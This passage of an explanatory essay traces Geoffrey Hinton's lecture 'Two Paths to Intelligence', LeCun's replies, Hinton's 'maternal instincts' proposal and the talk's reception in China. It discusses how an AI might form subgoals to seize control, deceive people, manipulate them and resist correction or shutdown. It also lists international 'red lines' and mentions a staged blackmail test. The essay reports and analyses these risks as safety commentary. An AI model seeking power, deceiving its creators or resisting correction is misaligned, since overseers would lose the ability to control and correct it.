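He said that language models react instead of planning because they perform a fixed number of computing steps between input and output. They also learn from text, which leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. At five months, babies are not surprised when a toy car pushed off a platform seems to float, but by ten months they are, because they have learned that unsupported objects fall. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which no machine could do.

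LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect long answers to fail. A language model produces one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has less than 1 per cent. But the formula applies only if the model never corrects a mistake, and later models write out their reasoning and check it as they go. If a model corrects 99 per cent of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 per cent, and the 500-token answer is correct about 95 per cent of the time. Writing out the reasoning also weakens the objection about fixed steps, because the model performs more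 computation with each token it adds.

LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use models of this kind. The deadline is June 2028, but the prediction already looks poor because language models were still at the centre of the field three and a half years after the talk.

LeCun's case for safety does not depend on that prediction. He proposed a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a set of costs, which measure how bad each result would be. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs would be "hard wired and immutable" and act as guard rails, so that the system "won't want to take over the world". These guard rails correspond to $c$ in the calculation above. LeCun illustrated planning with the same example as Hinton, in which someone who wants to travel from New York to Beijing has to get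 to the airport first. LeCun's machine would therefore form subgoals, and only its costs would keep it from seeking control.

Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University raised the concern that the cost module might not work as specified. LeCun replied that designing the costs would be "fairly straightforward", though not trivial, and that one mistake would not let AI escape control. Engineers could train some costs from people's ratings of the system's outputs, but this is the weakest part of his answer. A network trained on ratings is most reliable on cases similar to those people have rated, but a powerful planner searches for any action that scores well, including unfamiliar actions that the network scores wrongly.

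LeCun also compared asking whether superintelligence can be safe to asking an engineer in 1930 whether turbojets could be safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, and decades of careful work later made them extremely reliable. But engineers could learn from turbojet failures and try again, and Hinton fears a failure that would leave no chance to do so. LeCun conceded that if superintelligence took the form of language models, "then of course we should be scared because those systems are not controllable". His reassurance applied to machines that nobody had built, while companies kept improving language models.

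In July 2025, the journalist Nicholas Thompson put LeCun's claims about ability to Hinton in the Digital Watch interview, and Hinton replied, "it's improving on all those fronts". He agrees with LeCun that seeing and handling objects are more efficient ways to learn about the world. But he told Zhao that language models build primitive world models anyway. For example, he said, a model that sees only lists of moves in a game will in effect learn a model of the board. Thompson also raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on the hardest puzzles. Hinton replied that people who give up on very hard problems may be poor at reasoning, but nobody concludes that they cannot reason at all.

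These replies address LeCun's doubts about ability well, but they are weaker against his claim that designers can build the right objectives into a new kind of system. By the end of 2025, Hinton himself had come to hope for something similar.

### From control to care

Hinton publicly proposed in August 2025 that companies give AI "maternal instincts". He told Zhao that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one. Mothers have evolved so that they cannot bear the sound of their babies crying, get hormonal rewards for looking after them, and genuinely care about them. In his proposal, "we're the babies", AI is a mother that cares more about people than about itself, and if one such system turned against people, the others would restrain it.

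Strictly speaking, the mother is not an exception to his rule, because the baby has very little control over her. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it sleeps, what it eats and when it sees a doctor. The baby is safe because she cares about it. Hinton had given up on keeping people in charge and was looking for another way to keep them safe. He expected technology leaders to dislike the idea because people would not be in charge.

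He also argued that a caring AI would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts. This follows from the subgoal argument, because changing a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. But for the same reason, a system with a slightly wrong goal, such as one that cared about people's comfort but not their freedom, would have a reason to resist correction. Developers would therefore need to get the goal nearly right before the system became too capable for them to change.

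Mind Revolution raises a different objection, that self-preservation would override care in any conflict because AI arrives at self-preservation by reasoning, while training merely adds care. This misreads how subgoals work, since on Hinton's account an agent tries to survive because survival serves its goals. If its main goal were people's welfare, it would have a reason to accept being switched off whenever that was better for them. The harder question is how to instil such a goal and check that it is there. Evolution had an enormous number of generations to produce maternal care, and Hinton said in 2026 that "almost no resources" were going into the equivalent for AI.

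The proposal and Bengio's plan for AI that does not act made Hinton somewhat more hopeful, but his estimates of the danger remained high. In July 2025 he had put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 per cent within 20 years, while calling all such numbers "gut feelings". Lichtenberg gives his 2026 figure as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within 30 years. In response to Hinton's references to new "beings", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models are only "interactive fiction" that imitates the language of real ones. This is an objection to Hinton's belief that AI is already conscious, but not to the subgoal argument, which requires only that a system act towards goals, whether or not it feels anything.

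Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning from that month that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no bad actor is involved. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that by late November he was pleased that the AI company Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology.

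## Other versions of the talk and its reception in China

Hinton gave "Two Paths to Intelligence" at least three times in under seven weeks, and the Beijing talk was the second. He then changed the title and gradually replaced the comparison between brains and computers with discussion of language models and the danger of an AI takeover.

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | Cambridge | Two Paths to Intelligence |
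| 10 June 2023 | BAAI conference, Beijing | Two Paths to Intelligence |
| 10 July 2023 | ACL conference, Toronto | Two Paths to Intelligence |
| 27 October 2023 | University of Toronto | Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence? |
| November 2023 | MIT | Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence? |
| 19 February 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence? |
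| 2 June 2025 | Bristol | Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence? |
| 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence? |
| 29 January 2026 | Queen's University, Canada | Living with Alien Beings |
| 26 May 2026 | MIT | Are We Creating Alien Beings? |

### How the lecture changed

The Cambridge organisers announced a lecture on the risks of AI, but Hinton's abstract, which also appears in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), is about learning and does not mention risk. It ends with the prediction that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". In Beijing, Hinton went on to discuss bad actors, deception and loss of control. He may well have done so in Cambridge too, since the abstract only set out what he planned to say.

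A month after Beijing, Hinton spoke to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study how computers handle language. The abstract for *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) has little in common with the Cambridge one apart from the title, and does not mention analog hardware or loss of control. In it he promised a forty-year history of neural language models, including "whether they understand what they are saying", and ended by asking whether current models have subjective experience. He also planned to speculate on how a brain could implement something like a transformer, the network design behind large language models. If a brain can do that, the two paths differ more in how they learn and share knowledge than in what they compute.

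For his University of Toronto lecture in October, Hinton went back to the Cambridge text and revised it, keeping the misspelling "idiosynchratic", which he or an editor corrected for MIT. He added that digital hardware makes a model "immortal" and that analog hardware would "mimic biology". He also cut the sentence offering to describe a learning algorithm for analog machines. He had still presented one, the forward-forward algorithm, in Beijing, but it was less relevant to a lecture that concluded in favour of the digital path.

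The MIT abstract ends with new material. Hinton wrote that digital intelligences should be "less susceptible to religion and wars" because they are immortal and did not evolve, but that people could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted control. The most urgent research question was therefore how to make sure that such systems "never want to take control". He had already said in Beijing that not having evolved was a small advantage. His appeal to young researchers there had left open whether people would restrain the machines or shape what they want. By November he had chosen to shape what they want, and his later "maternal instincts" proposal takes the same approach. Immortality is a doubtful source of comfort, though, since people can still delete every copy of a model or refuse to run it.

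Language models took up much of the spoken lecture as well. According to a chapter list reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Hinton spent about 11 minutes of the Toronto talk on the two kinds of computation, nearly 30 on how language models work and whether they understand, and under 8 on controlling superintelligence. He was also gloomier than in Beijing, where he had said he was "just nervous". The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him as saying "My guess is that they will take over" and that humanity was probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. He added that he hoped he was wrong.

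Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the university, suggested a reason for hope. She said a conversational partner can be interesting without being smarter than you, as long as they know something you don't, so the best AI systems might take people's side. This is a reason a superintelligence might want people around, but not a reason to think it would leave them in charge. What people know would also become less valuable as machines learned to see and handle the world for themselves, which Hinton expected to speed up their learning.

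According to Cherwell's *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks*, Hinton promised a "genuine public lecture" at Oxford and explained the basics of AI, why he thinks it understands, and its dangers. By June 2025 the title was the same, but the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* opens with a tiny language model instead of hardware. Hinton built the model in 1985 and used it to reconcile two theories of meaning. In one theory, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and in the other, it is a set of features.

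The titles of Hinton's 2026 talks present the contest between the two paths as more or less decided and raise the question of how people can live with the winner. According to MIT CSAIL's undated abstract, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton planned to discuss why the public is not more frightened and to attack the "crazy idea" that language models are just "stochastic parrots", meaning machines that repeat likely strings of words. According to Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026), he gave a lecture with the same main title at Queen's on 29 January, where he still explained weight sharing. The abstract for his May lecture at MIT, in MIT IMES's *Judith Richter Lecture*, compares understanding a sentence to folding a protein rather than to translating the sentence into symbols.

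At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, Hinton was the host and no longer the main speaker (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). He introduced Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men warned that the time left to solve this problem was shrinking fast.

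### Press coverage in June 2023

The Beijing talk attracted much less attention than its later fame would suggest. The Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), published the day after the conference closed, mostly covered Sam Altman of OpenAI and the physicist Max Tegmark. It named Hinton once, as the AI "godfather", in a sentence that also mentioned LeCun, and reported nothing he said. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), a newsletter on Chinese policy, also led with Altman, while Synced covered Hinton's argument at much greater length.

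Altman and Tegmark both spoke about China. Tegmark called the country "uniquely positioned" to help shape global rules for AI, and Altman said that great powers had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips eight months earlier, so their remarks had an obvious political use, whereas Hinton spoke about conductances, weights and deception. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that regulation was urgent but that geopolitical tension would make an international rule hard to agree on.

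At the same conference, BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, announced that the institute was releasing its Wu Dao 3.0 models as open source, including language models with 7 billion and 33 billion weights. He said that no single company or institution should monopolise the technology. Nobody can recall the copies once weights are published, which makes them a clear example of what Hinton called immortal computation.

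Some Chinese scientists were worried about AI safety long before Hinton spoke. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of them in the late 2010s. Chinese researchers also signed the global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023, shortly before the conference. Others were less convinced. In *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What China and the US could discuss in a dialogue on AI"), Tsinghua University researchers wrote that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and that talk of human extinction had a tinge of "science fiction and romanticism". They still wanted China and the United States to take on responsibility for governing AI.

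### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Hinton's next important connection with BAAI came nine months later, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, small meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Russell, Yao and Zhang had all been on the programme at the BAAI conference. If the conference contributed to the Dialogues, it probably did so more through those contacts than through Hinton's closing talk, since he neither convened the first meeting nor signed its statement.

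BAAI helped to host the second Dialogue, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including Hinton, and lists five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross:

- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving their creators

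The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and wanted more than a third of AI research spending to go to safety. Hinton's warning in Beijing centered on power-seeking and deception, but Bengio and Russell had similar concerns, so the presence of those two risks on the list is weak evidence of his influence.

The signatories are better evidence that views at BAAI were compatible with Hinton's. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Huang, along with Zhang Hongjiang, the institute's founding chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan, its later director. Zhang had already signed the first statement. That same month he said that AI could lead to human extinction, that every future model should need a safety certificate, and that at least 10 or 15 per cent of research spending should go to safety, well below the one third he had endorsed by signing. The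 head of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, but Concordia AI points out that their signatures did not commit either company to anything.

Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who also signed, offered a practical version of the same idea. He proposed global rules, like those for civil aviation, for the few dangers that all countries share, such as loss of control. Each country could then regulate ordinary uses of AI as it liked.

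Hinton probably did not attend the Beijing meeting in person, although *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) includes him among the "attendees". According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 "appears to be" his first visit to China. If so, he gave "Two Paths to Intelligence" by video. He signed the statement of the third Dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024. In a newsletter that seems to describe that meeting, the journalist Meaghan Tobin reported that he "participated remotely". The Venice group called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on ways to verify them.

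Hinton attended the fourth Dialogue in person, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. In June 2023 he had predicted that superintelligent systems would learn to deceive people. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Propensity is a stronger claim than capability, and staged tests such as the blackmail case are weak evidence for it. The signatories asked for safety testing before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

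### The Shanghai speech

On 26 July 2025, Hinton gave a keynote at the World AI Conference, China's most important AI event. This time reporters quoted him at length. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he repeated his argument about subgoals and said that AI would be able to manipulate people as easily as adults manipulate three-year-olds. He also compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who can either train it not to attack or get rid of it. But "for AI, we have no way to eliminate it", he said, because too many industries already depend on it.

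The speech also kept the language-model material from the other lectures. Chen Zishuai and Li Jing (2025) report Hinton's claim that people understand language in almost the same way as large language models and also "hallucinate". Their long article in Global Times' Chinese edition, *数字智能是否会取代生物智能*, uses a translation of Hinton's title.

What he had lacked in Beijing was a proposal for governments. In Shanghai he suggested that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results. He told Jin and Qian that countries would be glad to share because none of them wants AI to take over. A simple condition shows what this assumes. Let $d$ be the amount by which a safety method would lower the chance of a takeover by a rival's AI, $L$ the loss from such a takeover, and $r$ the advantage the method would hand to the rival. Sharing pays if

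$$dL > r.$$

If $d$ is one percentage point, a government should share the method whenever it considers a takeover more than 100 times as bad as losing the advantage it gives away. That condition seems easy to meet, since a takeover would be a catastrophe for every country. But a government that puts $d$ near zero because it thinks the danger is remote will keep the method to itself, and so will one that finds it cannot explain the method without revealing how to build a more capable model.

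On this trip, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a deputy minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised the risk of losing control of AI with them, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed. Concordia AI promotes AI safety and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it is not a neutral observer. Premier Li Qiang said at the opening that people should always control AI, but Concordia AI acknowledges that his main points closely resembled those of his speech a year earlier, before Hinton's visit.

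The most striking Chinese warning at the conference came from Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. He argued that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had also been on the programme in Beijing in 2023. His argument differs from Hinton's because it depends on AI improving AI.

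### Chinese objections

*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) is the most direct reply to the Shanghai speech. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, described scientists and officials nodding gravely at Hinton's warning and then returning to fierce competition. She asked why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is existential, and answered that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. For example, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. She recommended that different systems of governance compete and learn from each other, without waiting for one global agreement.

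Dong explains persuasively why declarations achieve so little, and her account is a serious problem for Hinton's expectation that countries will share. But it doesn't bear on whether he is right about the machines. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards are needed however people define the risk.

Zhong Xinlong, of the government-affiliated CCID research institute, was more concerned about the harm caution could do. He told Chen Zishuai and Li Jing that science fiction had influenced public ideas of machine intelligence, and that contrasting biological with digital intelligence overlooked how varied intelligence can be. He warned against both complacency and excessive worry. He said China could miss a valuable period for development if it adopted restrictions because of distant and unclear theoretical risks.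 This is a reasonable argument against badly chosen restrictions, but it assumes that the risks are distant, which Hinton had come to doubt.

Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, told the same reporters that Hinton assumes the functionalist view that a sufficiently complex information-processing system could become conscious. The opposing view ties consciousness to life, emotion and moral judgment. That dispute matters for Hinton's claims about subjective experience but not for his subgoal argument. Liu also raised two questions closer to Hinton's fear: whether a system that can keep changing itself would still share human goals, and whether one that can refuse orders is still a tool.

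Audiences in China also heard from foreign sceptics, including Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found the study of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people "that benefit from it" were stoking an exaggerated fear of AI, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

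### The position in 2026

The fifth Dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Its statement was mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that within a year, groups with little technical skill could carry out some cyberattacks previously possible only for states. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow and listed loss of control among later challenges. Tsinghua's account does not name Hinton among the participants.

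Chinese academics continued to study superintelligence. A Fudan University group led by Yang (2026) prepared a report on its risks, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, for that year's World AI Conference. Chinese media also continued to cover Hinton. On 6 November, Sina reposted an article about an interview he had given to The Guardian three days earlier, *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026) ("The latest warning from the 'godfather of AI'"). The danger in its headline was that AI could tear society apart.
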